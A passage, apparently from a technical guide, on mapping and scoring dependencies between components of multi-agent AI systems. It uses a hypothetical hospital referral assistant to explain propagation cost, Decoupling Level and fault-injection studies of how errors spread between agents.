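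Building a dependency map from traces requires merging each component's steps across as many runs as can be collected. The hard part is deciding which steps to connect, because a trace shows the order of events, but a step doesn't necessarily depend on the ones before it.

Zhao gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes between the first and last steps, the booking fails even though every step ran in the right order. The trace records all three steps, but not that the third relied on the first.

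Mapping dependencies requires a rule for connecting steps, and Zhao used different rules for different collections of traces. In one set of database tasks, Zhao treated an important write as dependent on every earlier read, which gives an upper limit on the reads it depended on. For files and web pages, each step was linked to the most recent step that had used the same file or page. In another set of tasks, a step that used an identifier, such as an order number, was linked to the latest step that had produced it.

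The choice of which earlier reads to connect to an output greatly affects the number of links. Suppose the referral planner reads six stored results and then drafts a letter that reflects two of them. Connecting the draft to every earlier read gives six links, while connecting it only to the latest gives one, and both are wrong. Zhao warns that even a link that appears directly in a trace shows shared access to a resource, "not proven reliance."

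Developers can narrow this down by having each component log exactly what it reads and writes. The planner's log might list the stored results that went into its prompt and the version of each referral rule. Adding these logs takes development time, and in a hospital they create another store of confidential data to protect. They also don't show how the model used its input. All six results may have been in the prompt, and to find out which ones affected the output, developers have to change them one at a time and rerun the step.

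### Combining the methods

Each method has its own blind spots, including interviews with the people who built the system.

| Method | Main cost | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code analysis** | Keeping the analyser up to date with each framework | Paths that the program permits, used or not | Permissions, tools added at run time, finished products |
| **Traces** | Collecting enough varied runs | Links in actual use | Rare paths, reliance, shared models |
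| **Added logging** | Development time and storage | Exact reads and writes | Components without logging, what the model ignored |
| **Interviews** | Builders' time | Permissions, informal arrangements, reasons for a design | Whatever the builders forgot or never knew |

A sensible order is to map the links in the code, add those in the traces, and then ask the builders about any differences, which they can usually explain. A link that appears only in the traces may come from a tool that the program attaches as it runs. One that appears only in the code may be an unused leftover or a fallback that no recorded run has needed.

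Interviews shouldn't come first, because the mappers may then look only for what they were told about. At OpenAI, an interview might only have confirmed that the agents worked in isolation. Buyers of finished products have fewer options. For example, a hospital that buys a referral assistant may have neither its code nor full traces, so it would have to fill in many cells in its map from the vendor's answers.

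### Why a bill of materials is not a map

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, which resembles a dependency map. CISA describes it as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients." Its main purpose is security. When someone discovers a flaw in a software package, companies can search their inventories to see which products contain that package.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on what such an inventory should include for an AI system. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency, describes the inventory as a mapping of components and their dependencies. But "dependency" has a narrower meaning in the guidelines than in a design structure matrix, namely that one piece of software includes another or largely derives from it. Recorded this way,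 the referral assistant would be a tree with the product at the top and seven components underneath, and the matrix cells between those components would all be blank.

A separate item in the guidelines, "system data flow," comes closer. It covers where information comes from and where it goes, including the protocols agents use to communicate. A company could satisfy it with a short description, a link to one, or a complete list of flows. A mapper could fill in many cells from the complete list, but the list would still leave out permissions and shared resources.

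A longer inventory also doesn't necessarily contain more links between components. Wang and colleagues ran several bill-of-materials tools on 100 agent programs. Trusera's tool produced 3,615 entries and no links, Cisco's produced 141 components and 22 links, and AgentFlow produced 2,295 components and 1,008 links. Here too, the researchers compared totals, not accuracy.

Several groups are trying to adapt the format to agents. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose recording what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, along with its credentials and the points where a person must approve an action. They filled in the format for 13 open-source agents, then made 33 changes to the records, such as removing an approval step, and their software identified every one. They changed only fields that the format already covers, so the test shows that the comparison works, but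 not that a busy team would keep the record current. The format would still help greatly with permissions, which code analysis handles badly.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines a similar document that would also list system prompts, the initial contents of memory, and outside servers that can insert instructions while the agent runs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) does record links, but they show which installable skill packages need which others, not how the agent's parts affect one another.

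CycloneDX, a widely used standard for bills of materials, may go furthest. Its developers announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, which would let companies record a blueprint of a system's data flows and trust boundaries, what an agent is allowed to do and what it has done, and the evidence for each entry. A company that recorded all of this would have most of a dependency map.

An ordinary inventory is still the easiest place to spot a shared model. The G7 guidelines ask for each model's identifier and lineage, meaning the earlier model its makers adapted. Such a record for the hospital's planner and checker would show their common base model, even if the vendor sold the two under different names.

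### Common mapping errors

Most errors on a dependency map don't show up as gaps, so the mappers have to search for them. These examples all use the referral assistant.

| Error | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversed direction** | The mark for the checker's use of the draft is in the planner's row | Read each row aloud to the component's builder as "this depends on..." |
| **Intended access only** | The tool executor is meant to read waiting times, but its password also lets it edit patient records | List everything that each password or token allows |
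| **Missing shared component** | The planner and the checker use one base model | Sort components by model, supplier, storage and account, and look for repeats |
| **Missing outside loop** | The record writer saves a referral that the tool executor reads months later | For everything that the system writes, find out who reads it |
| **Order mistaken for reliance** | The router runs before the checker, so a mapper marks a direct link | Change the router's output but keep the draft fixed, and see whether the verdict changes |
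| **Outdated map** | A developer lets the checker read the referral rules and tells nobody | Repeat the extraction at each release and compare the results |

A language model may give different verdicts on the same draft, so the test for mistaken order requires running the checker several times on each version and comparing approval rates. The checker depends on the router indirectly, through the planner, and the test shows only whether there is also a direct link.

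A more general check is for two people to map the same system separately, using the same boundary and grain, then go back to the evidence where they disagree. If they still disagree about many cells, the team should treat any score from either map as a rough guess.

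## Scoring a dependency map

A team with a dependency map will often also want a coupling score, to compare two designs or to notice when a product is becoming more tightly coupled. Agent frameworks tend not to supply one. *The Contagion Tensor* (2026), a paper on how strongly agents influence one another's output, points out that three well-known frameworks, MetaGPT, CAMEL and AutoGen, offer no standardized coupling metric. Software engineers, however, have proposed dozens. Coulin, Detante and colleagues (2019) reviewed 56 papers in *Software Architecture Metrics* and found that half of them measured coupling, more than measured any other property.

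### Counting direct links

The simplest scores count the marks in the matrix. A component's direct fan-in is the number of components that depend on it directly, counted by the marks in its column. Its direct fan-out is the number of components it depends on directly, counted by the marks in its row. The referral assistant has eight direct links.

| Component | Direct fan-in | Direct fan-out |
|---|---|---|
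| **Router** | 2 | 0 |
| **Retriever** | 1 | 1 |
| **Memory** | 1 | 1 |
| **Planner** | 2 | 3 |
| **Tool executor** | 1 | 1 |
| **Checker** | 1 | 1 |
| **Record writer** | 0 | 1 |

Density is the share of possible links that exist. With L links among N components, it is L / (N × (N − 1)), or 8/42 = 19.0% for the assistant. Dividing by all 49 cells, including the diagonal, would give 16.3%, so densities are comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

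In *Bridging Requirements and Architecture*, Li et al. (2026) use a similar score for software designs, the average number of incoming and outgoing links per component. The assistant's average is 16/7, or about 2.3, because each link is counted twice, once for each component it connects. They use such metrics alongside inspection of the designs and practitioner feedback, and say that the metrics are not a standalone score of quality.

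Direct counts are easy to explain and hard to get wrong, but they can be badly misleading about a component. The record writer has only one link, the fewest of any part of the assistant. Yet it changes patients' records, and a mistake by the router, the retriever or the planner can reach those records through the checker.

### The visibility matrix

To include such paths, engineers compute a visibility matrix, which marks every direct and indirect dependency. An engineer can do this by hand by taking a component's row, adding the rows of every component marked in it, and repeating until no new dependencies appear. For example, the record writer depends on the checker, which depends on the planner. The planner depends on the router, the retriever and memory, and memory depends on the tool executor. The record writer therefore depends, directly or indirectly, on every other component.

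A computer can do the same with matrix multiplication. If M is the original matrix, with 1 for a mark and 0 for a blank, then M² counts the two-step paths between components, M³ counts the three-step paths, and so on. The visibility matrix is

V = M⁰ + M¹ + M² + ... + Mᴺ⁻¹, with every entry above zero set to 1.

M⁰ has a 1 in each diagonal cell and 0 everywhere else, so each component counts as reaching itself. The last step is necessary because several paths can connect the same two components. For instance, the planner depends on the router both directly and through the retriever.

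In the assistant's visibility matrix below, X marks a direct dependency, • marks an indirect one, and – marks a component's dependence on itself. All three count as 1.

| | Router | Retriever | Memory | Planner | Tool executor | Checker | Record writer | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Router** | – | | | | | | | 1 |
| **Retriever** | X | – | | | | | | 2 |
| **Memory** | • | • | – | • | X | | | 5 |
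| **Planner** | X | X | X | – | • | | | 5 |
| **Tool executor** | • | • | • | X | – | | | 5 |
| **Checker** | • | • | • | X | • | – | | 6 |
| **Record writer** | • | • | • | • | • | X | – | 7 |
| **Column sum** | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 31 |

The map has 16 indirect dependencies, twice as many as direct ones. Baldwin and colleagues call a component's row sum its visibility fan-out and its column sum its visibility fan-in. The record writer now has the highest fan-out, 7. The router has the highest fan-in, because sending a letter to the wrong specialty can spoil every later step.

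### Propagation cost

Propagation cost is the share of cells in the visibility matrix that contain a 1:

Propagation cost = (sum of all row sums) / N² = 31/49 = 63.3%.

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) interprets propagation cost as the average share of a system that a change to one randomly chosen component could affect. Because the measure covers possible effects, it counts a dependency path in full whether errors travel along it every day or never.

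A score of 63.3% is hard to judge on its own. Seven components with no links would score 7/49, or 14.3%, because each reaches itself. Seven in a chain, each depending only on the one before, would score 28/49, or 57.1%. So most of the assistant's score comes from being a short pipeline, and the loop between planner, tool executor and memory adds only about six points.

If the planner no longer read memory, the loop would disappear and the total would drop to 24 of 49, or 49.0%. Removing that one mark of the eight would clear seven cells. But the hospital would be worse off, because the product needs some of the paths that raise its propagation cost. Without this one, the planner would request the clinics' waiting times and never receive the answers.

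In *A Design Structure Matrix Approach for Measuring Co-Change-Modularity of Software Products*, Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues (2018) object that a single link can change the score too much. A chain of five components fills 15 of 25 cells. Adding a dependency from the last component to the first turns the chain into a ring and fills all 25. Yet a five-component hierarchy in which every component depends directly on all those below it scores the same 15 as the chain, with ten links between components instead of four.

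Their alternative gives longer paths less weight. They put a 1 in each diagonal cell of M and add up all the entries of

eᴹ = M⁰ + M¹ + M²/2! + M³/3! + ...

The chain now scores 29.56, the ring 36.94 and the full hierarchy 56.74. The referral assistant scores 60.6, which falls to 50.5 when the planner stops reading memory. This 17% drop is smaller than the 23% drop in propagation cost, so the weighted score depends less on that one link.

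The weighted score has no fixed maximum, so it can't be read as a proportion. It also assumes that influence fades with distance at a particular rate. That rate comes from the exponential function, and no one has measured it for language models passing text to one another. Benkoczi and colleagues designed the score for files that programmers tend to change together, where they had some evidence that longer paths matter less.

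### Cyclic groups and the core

The members of a cyclic group all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, so they have the same visibility fan-in and fan-out. Baldwin and colleagues find these groups by sorting the components by the two numbers and looking for ties. In the assistant, the planner, the tool executor and memory each have a visibility fan-in of 5 and a visibility fan-out of 5, and they form its only cyclic group.

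Components can also tie by coincidence. When the planner no longer reads memory, the tool executor and the checker both have a fan-in of 2 and a fan-out of 4, although neither depends on the other. Checking the visibility matrix for just the tied components catches this, because any blank cell means they are not one cyclic group.

Baldwin and colleagues call the largest cyclic group the core, and sort the other components by comparing their visibility scores with the core's.

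| Type | Visibility fan-in | Visibility fan-out | In the referral assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Core** | Same for all members | Same for all members | Planner, tool executor, memory |
| **Shared** | At least the core's | Below the core's | Router, retriever |
| **Control** | Below the core's | At least the core's | Checker, record writer |
| **Peripheral** | Below the core's | Below the core's | None |

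A "control" component uses many others, and few others use it. The name is unfortunate because it has nothing to do with safety controls. Faults spread from shared components through the core to control components, which is the most useful result so far for the hospital. A fault in the router or the retriever can reach everything in the core, the three core components need testing together, and errors from all the other components end up in the record writer.

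Baldwin and colleagues call a whole system's architecture "core-periphery" if its largest cyclic group contains more than 6% of the components and is at least one and a half times the size of the next largest. The assistant easily qualifies, with three of its seven components (43%) in its largest group. But they chose these thresholds for programs with hundreds or thousands of files, and admit that the boundaries are arbitrary. On any map with 33 components or fewer, a loop of two exceeds 6%, so a team with a small AI system would do better to list its loops by name than to apply these thresholds.

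Finding a loop also doesn't show whether an error grows or fades as it goes round. That depends on how strongly each component reacts to the one before it. The spectral criterion tests for this using the eigenvalues of a matrix of those strengths, but a map that marks only whether a dependency exists doesn't contain the measurements needed to build the matrix.

### Why revealing a risk can lower the score

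Adding the base model that the planner and checker share to the map as an eighth component reveals the risk of a common-cause failure, but it also lowers the propagation cost.

| Version of the map | Direct links | Density | Filled cells | Propagation cost | Largest cyclic group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 8 | 19.0% | 31 of 49 | 63.3% | 3 |
| **Planner doesn't read memory** | 7 | 16.7% | 24 of 49 | 49.0% | None |
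| **Base model added** | 10 | 17.9% | 37 of 64 | 57.8% | 3 |

Adding the base model as the eighth component creates 15 new cells. Six of them are filled, one because the base model reaches itself and five because the planner, tool executor, memory, checker and record writer depend on it. That is 40%, below the map's previous 63.3%, so the average falls.

Adding a shared model could not have raised this score. A component that depends on nothing else leaves the rest of its own row blank, so even if all seven existing components relied on it, it would fill only eight of the 15 new cells, or 53%. In a small, tightly connected system, a team that maps its shared models will get a better score than one that leaves them out.

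The average number of components a component depends on, itself included, does go up, from 31/7 (4.4) to 37/8 (4.6). That is one reason to report the number of components and the total next to the percentage.

Even a corrected average wouldn't show that the checker isn't independent of what it checks. A more direct test is to cross out the planner and see what the checker still depends on. On the original map, the checker has no other dependencies. On the new map, it still depends on the base model, as does the planner, so a flaw in the base model can cause errors in both. The same test would reveal the shared dependency in the help desk, where the checker compares each draft with the outdated policy that the writer used.

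### Linux, Mozilla and other large programs

The best demonstrations of these scores come from ordinary software. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005; final version 2006) used propagation cost and related measures to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla browser. Linux was more modular than the first version of Mozilla, but after Mozilla's developers redesigned it to be more modular, it surpassed Linux on modularity.

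Baldwin and colleagues later mapped two versions of Mozilla, one from April 1998, before the redesign, and one from December 1998, after it. The sizes of the four groups are enough to calculate a minimum propagation cost, because every core or control file depends on every core and shared file.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | 13% | 3% |
| **Core** | 33% | 15% |
| **Peripheral** | 27% | 36% |
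| **Control** | 27% | 46% |
| **Minimum propagation cost** | 60% × 46% = 28% | 61% × 18% = 11% |

These minimums apply only to this map, which includes links between classes as well as function calls. A map with fewer types of link could give a much lower score for the same program. Still, the researchers knew from interviews that the redesign was meant to reduce complexity, and the core shrank by more than half. So the scores can detect a deliberate improvement in structure, but this doesn't show whether the redesign also reduced defects.

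The commercial product that scored about the same as early Mozilla on direct coupling had only 3.5% of its files in its core, about a tenth of Mozilla's share. Baldwin and colleagues found no simple statistic, such as the number of files or the average number of links per file, that they could use to detect a large core reliably without tracing the indirect links.

The full sample covered 1,286 releases of 17 applications. About two thirds of the releases had a core-periphery architecture, but the core ranged from 1% to 75% of all files, even though some of the applications did similar jobs. Core files were often scattered. One Linux release had 118 of them, spread over eight of its ten main directories, and someone reading the code one directory at a time would have been unlikely to notice that they formed a single loop. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers don't claim it represents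 the industry.

Density is a poor substitute for tracing paths, because the pattern of links can matter more than their number. MacCormack and colleagues' 2012 study compared five pairs of similar products, with one in each pair developed by a loosely organized open-source community and the other by a small, close-knit team. In the spreadsheet pair, the open-source program had a higher density (1.6% against 1.4%) but a much lower propagation cost (23.6% against 54.3%).

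### Decoupling Level

*Decoupling Level* (Mo, Cai and colleagues, 2016) criticizes propagation cost for depending on the number of files. In its sample of open-source projects, 70% of those with more than 1,000 files had a propagation cost below 20%, compared with about 48% of the smaller ones.

Large programs may have lower coupling scores partly because they really are more modular. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that developers of large programs have more to gain from keeping the core small, because nobody can understand thousands of entangled files. But part of the effect is certainly arithmetic. Doubling the number of files quadruples the number of cells in the dependency matrix, and MacCormack and colleagues noted that programs usually add links more slowly than that. In every program they had analysed, propagation cost stayed constant or fell as the system grew.

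Mo and colleagues' alternative, Decoupling Level, measures how much of a system people can change separately. It sorts files into layers so that each file depends only on files in its own module or in the layers above, and modules in the same layer don't depend on each other. The score is the total of each module's contribution.

- **Above the bottom layer:** (files in the module / all files) × (1 − files below that depend on the module / all files below).
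- **In the bottom layer:** files in the module / all files. If the module has more than five files, this is divided by the base-5 logarithm of that number.

A higher score is better. In a system with a single layer of 100 files, 25 modules of four files score 100%, four modules of 25 score 50%, and one module of 100 scores 35%. The limit of five files per module comes partly from the average size of modules in 41 projects and partly from psychological research on how many chunks of information people can handle at once.

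The researchers tested the measure on 108 open-source and 21 commercial projects. In 16 projects with a series of releases and no known major redesign, Decoupling Level varied by an average of 2% and propagation cost by 12%. These figures make propagation cost look less stable than it is, because the researchers divided each score's variation by its mean, and propagation cost is usually the smaller number. In one commercial project, Decoupling Level ranged from 74% to 80% over six releases and propagation cost only from 11% to 13%, yet propagation cost was still less stable by their method.

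A longer history of that project is better evidence. Over 29 versions, Decoupling Level changed by ten points or more four times, and the project's architect could explain each change. Propagation cost changed clearly only the first time. In one case, Decoupling Level fell from 65% to 48% after a redesign that the architect had expected to be an improvement, and the researchers found several large loops that the developers hadn't yet removed. In another version, propagation cost rose by two points because the developers had added a well-isolated spreadsheet component, which the architect didn't consider a deterioration. This is only one project, but the architect's account gives some independent reason to trust Decoupling Level.

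Mo and colleagues also used the revision histories of 41 projects to compare the scores with how often different commits and different programmers had to change the same files. Correlations ranged from −0.61 to −0.77 for Decoupling Level and from 0.53 to 0.68 for propagation cost. Decoupling Level correlated somewhat more strongly throughout, but they don't report whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. They averaged each score over a project's history, so the correlations don't show whether an earlier score predicts later work. They say they would have preferred to test that but had too little data between releases.

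*A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018), which followed a company through a redesign, used both measures and described them as complementary, with one rising as the other falls. But in Mo and colleagues' commercial project, the two measures fell together between versions 1.06 and 2.01, which would mean that the program had become both less coupled and harder to divide. When the measures disagree like this, there is good reason to look at the map itself.

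Decoupling Level has two weaknesses that matter for AI systems. First, it can miss dependencies that aren't visible in the code, which were the main reason two commercial projects were hard to maintain despite scoring in the top fifth. Mo and colleagues warn that the score may be inaccurate for systems made of separate services, which is how many agents and their tools are connected. Second, the score for a small map depends heavily on how the components are grouped. The referral assistant scores 14% if each step is its own layer, with the loop as one module, and 83% if all seven components form one module. Both groupings fit the written definitions, though the researchers' software would pick one.

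### A risk score with hand-set weights

None of these scores takes account of what a component does. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for banks' AI agents that does. Every agent starts with an inherent risk score of up to 38 points, based on the harm it could do, how little people supervise it and how powerful its tools are. When another agent fails its tests, every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly, is blocked from running and gets extra points:

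Composite risk = inherent risk + 15 × (failed agents it depends on) + 5 × (blocked agents it depends on).

Suppose the referral assistant's retriever fails. If we treat the planner, tool executor and memory as one unit, that unit gets 15 extra points, the checker gets 20 and the record writer gets 25.

The method requires a map without loops, so Narayanan and Nagaraj propose replacing a loop with a separate copy of each component for every round, up to a fixed limit. If each copy counts as an agent, as the formula implies, allowing the assistant one more round of lookups would add three blocked copies, which would oddly raise the checker's score by 15 points, as much as a second failure would.

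Narayanan and Nagaraj call the 15 and the 5 calibration choices, but they don't calibrate them against any data. Their only test is a simulation with 17 invented agents, 15 links and one forced failure. The simulation blocked exactly the six agents downstream of the failure, which the blocking rule guarantees. They sensibly keep the weights out of that rule, so a badly chosen weight can change which agents look most urgent but can't shut one down.

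That can still matter to someone deciding what to fix first. In the simulation, the agent that sends alerts about breached limits scores 36.4, just ahead of the position limit monitor at 35.0. If the smaller weight were 3 instead of 5, the alerting agent would score 34.4 and rank below the monitor. An agent that formats reports rises from 4.8 points to 29.8, above a perfectly healthy agent that reports the bank's capital.

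The formatter's jump suggests a problem with adding points at all. An upstream failure makes an agent more likely to do harm but doesn't change how much harm it can do. If risk is probability times harm, a failure should raise an agent's score in proportion to its potential harm, rather than add the same 15 points to a formatter and a trading system.

To justify the weights, researchers would need records of many upstream failures, including those that did no damage downstream, with a measure of the harm in each case. They could then estimate how much a failed or blocked agent adds to the harm, whether a second failure adds as much as the first, and whether adding the effects fits the data better than multiplying them. The fitted weights would also have to work on systems not used to fit them, and outperform a simpler method such as ranking the blocked agents by inherent risk alone. Until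 someone does this, a bank using the score should at least try a range of weights and distrust any ranking that changes with them.

### Choosing a score

| Score | Question it helps with | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct fan-in** | How many components would notice a change here first? | When damage travels through intermediaries |
| **Direct fan-out** | How many components does this one use directly? | When its one link leads to everything else, as with the record writer |
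| **Density** | How many of the possible links exist? | When the pattern of links matters more than their number |
| **Visibility fan-in** | How far could a fault here spread? | When most of the paths rarely or never carry errors |
| **Visibility fan-out** | How many components could spoil this one's work? | When a few of those components cause nearly all the trouble |
| **Propagation cost** | Has this system become more connected since the last version? | When the maps differ in size or grain, or one omits a shared model |
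| **Weighted propagation cost** | Are the connections mostly short or mostly long? | When influence doesn't fade with distance as the formula assumes |
| **Cyclic groups** | Which components need testing together? | When one wrong mark creates or hides a loop |
| **Core, shared, control, peripheral** | Where does a component sit relative to the largest loop? | When the map is so small that any loop counts as a large core |
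| **Decoupling Level** | How much of the system can people change separately? | When dependencies are missing from the code, or the map is very small |
| **Hand-weighted agent risk** | Which agents are most exposed to a current failure? | When someone treats the points as measured risk |

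## Measuring how errors pass between components

A dependency map of the hospital's referral assistant shows that a mistake by the router can reach a patient's record, but not how often that happens. To find out, testers can plant a harmless, known error in one component and count how often later components adopt it.

### Planting a known error

In fault injection, engineers deliberately plant faults in a system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, notes that many faults are too rare or unsafe to study by waiting for them in a live system. Planting them makes the conditions repeatable, as in Paul and Nandy's six-component test system.

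Suppose the hospital's team wants to test the link from memory to the planner. The team makes a copy of the assistant that can't write to real records and runs 100 old letters from doctors through it twice. Memory holds the true waiting time for cardiology, 12 weeks, in one run and a false figure, 3 weeks, in the other. If the planner's draft relies on the false figure for 40 of the 100 letters, the estimated passing rate for that link is 40%.

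If the planner can't write a usable draft from a letter even with the true figure, its failure in the altered run may have nothing to do with the planted error. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, therefore plants a fault only after the agent has solved the same task without one. It also checks whether the agent sees evidence against the planted fact before relying on it. If the doctor's letter mentions the 12-week wait, the planner overlooked a contradiction. If nothing else in its input does, the planner had no way to notice the error, and the hospital needs a better check on memory.

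Testers also have to distinguish relying on an error from mentioning it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores a trip-planning experiment with three agents and planted errors. The language model that scored the original runs had counted agents as hallucinating when they were only reporting a teammate's mistake. The clean runs were also partly contaminated, because the booking agent's history and goals still named the alternative airport.

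*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can do some of this work. It inserts delays, error messages or altered output at a chosen boundary, such as a tool call, and marks the affected step in the trace so testers can see where the fault entered.

### One wrong argument in a tool call

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, shows how much results depend on the scoring. Gurram intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent received the result for the wrong argument and continued. A program then checked the calls and the final answer against simulated tools, without using a language model.

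Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the runs with the wrong argument. In 286 pairs only the altered run failed, and in 47 pairs only the clean run did. Agents' results vary by chance, as those 47 pairs show, so the clean runs are necessary for comparison. The net effect is (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22 percentage points.

When Gurram had three language models judge the same runs by majority vote, the measured effect shrank to only 2.5 points. The judges could compare the answers only with task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. A hospital that used such a judge to measure how often errors pass between its AI components could wrongly conclude that they hardly spread.

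The planted errors had an effect of only 0.6 points on one model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, but it called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often made up the result instead. A component that ignores its input will look robust in any test of this kind, so testers should record whether the planted error reached the component. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and none failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats that comparison as descriptive because it selects runs by what happened after the error was planted. The models are now old, so the method is more useful than the rates.

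### A model of how errors spread

A passing rate for one link doesn't predict how errors will spread through a whole system, especially one with loops. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the kind of model epidemiologists use for infections. Each agent i has an adoption state sᵢ(t), the probability that it has adopted a particular false claim in round t. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts or depends on it, but not if the agent mentions the claim to reject it. Coverage is the average of these probabilities across all agents.

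The model has two parameters. The passing probability, β, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether by checking it or by losing track of it. The update rule is:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The symbol Π denotes the product of the terms for every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first part of the sum covers the case where agent i had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second covers the case where it hadn't, but at least one of the agents it reads passes the claim on.

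Suppose the planner has a 20% chance of having adopted a false waiting time, memory has a 50% chance, and none of the planner's other sources has adopted it. If β is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the planner's probability in the next round is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.42, more than double its current value.

Early on, when hardly any agent has adopted the claim, the rule becomes simpler. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and the chance that at least one source passes the claim is close to the sum of the separate chances. Each round then amounts to multiplying by a matrix:

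s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βM] × s(t)

M is the matrix of direct dependencies, and I is the identity matrix. According to the spectral criterion, an error grows under this rule if β × ρ(M) > δ, where ρ(M) is the spectral radius of M.

The spectral radius is the factor by which the number of paths through the map grows, in the long run, with each extra step. It equals the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. In a one-way chain, every path eventually ends, so the radius is 0. In a single ring, each path can continue in exactly one way, so the radius is 1. If five agents all read one another, each path can continue in four ways, so the radius is 4.

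The referral assistant has a spectral radius of 1 because the planner, tool executor and memory form a ring, so an error in that loop should grow if β is greater than δ. If the planner stops reading memory, the radius falls to 0 and the condition can never hold. Errors can still do harm, because the criterion covers sustained growth over many rounds, not a single pass down a chain. If each link passes an error 90% of the time, a mistake by the router will travel through the planner and the checker to the record writer 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

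### What the fitted values show

Xie and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the difference. They gave one of five agents a random codeword, ran five rounds, and checked which agents' outputs contained the codeword. They repeated this 20 times for each way of connecting the agents and chose the β and δ that best reproduced the average coverage. The spectral radii below follow from those connections.

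| Arrangement | β | δ | Spectral radius | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centralised:** a hub and four others read each other | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| **Layered:** each agent reads only the one before | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| **Decentralised:** every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The layered arrangement is a one-way chain, so β times the spectral radius is 0, which is below its tiny recovery rate. The criterion therefore predicts no growth, and a team using it as a safety test would have approved the chain, but the codeword reached 92% coverage.

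The decentralised arrangement has the lowest β but almost complete coverage, because each agent has four chances per round to pick up the codeword. If all four of its sources have adopted it, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%.

These values of β are hard to apply to other systems. A codeword has no meaning, so an agent has no reason to doubt it, and the experiment measures copying more than belief. Xie and colleagues also fitted two parameters to only four points per arrangement, and they started the model with every agent equally likely to have adopted the codeword instead of with one seeded agent. The fitted β therefore does not directly measure how often the codeword crossed a link. If β and δ stay the same, extra links can only raise coverage in the model, but coverage fell to 82% when they added a few random backward links to the chain.

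β also isn't fixed by the shape of the system. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs in which the planted claims concerned real tasks, two frameworks with a central hub had values of 0.22 (CrewAI) and 0.47 (LangGraph). Two chains had 0.59 and 0.985. The researchers describe their criterion as "a theoretical heuristic" and not as a calibrated predictor of risk. For a small system like the referral assistant, counting adoptions on each link is simpler and assumes less.

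Another of their experiments is more useful for choosing a coupling score. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the same two hub-based frameworks. The notice reached every agent when it started at the hub, but an average of only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at one of the others. Visibility scores can't show this difference, because the hub and the other agents belong to one cyclic group and therefore have the same visibility fan-in. Direct fan-in, the simplest score, does separate them, because several agents read the hub and only the hub reads each of the others.

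### When later agents weaken an error

A meaningful error may shrink as it passes from one agent to the next, because a later agent can recognize it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a language model judge supported each one.

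In the three-agent chains, the mean hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrections or weaker versions of earlier hallucinations, and only 7.3% were amplified hallucinations. But agents deleted or overcorrected another 15.2%, so some of the apparent improvement came from saying less. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

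It is also unclear how much of the fall came from correction. The averages for GPT-5.3 and Llama-3-70B match those for the first and third positions to six decimal places, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first and Llama always wrote last. Llama might have scored 0.272 even without reading the other models' answers. Finding out would require changing the order of the models or comparing each model's score with its score when working alone.

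The same agents can weaken an influence in one arrangement and strengthen it in another. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three agents judge one another's answers and adjust their preferred styles of reasoning in response. Liu estimated that only about 1.3% of a preference's influence would get through a chain of these agents. When all three judged one another, their preferences became more concentrated. Liu reports a spectral radius of 1.40 for the second case, which isn't comparable with Xie and colleagues' values because Liu's matrix has a 1 in every diagonal cell. Those entries guarantee a radius of at least 1, so only the excess over 1 is informative.

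### Building a prediction from measured parts

Measuring every possible combination of errors and agents would take far too long. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REPA, a method that measures how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combines the responses to predict the effect on the whole system.

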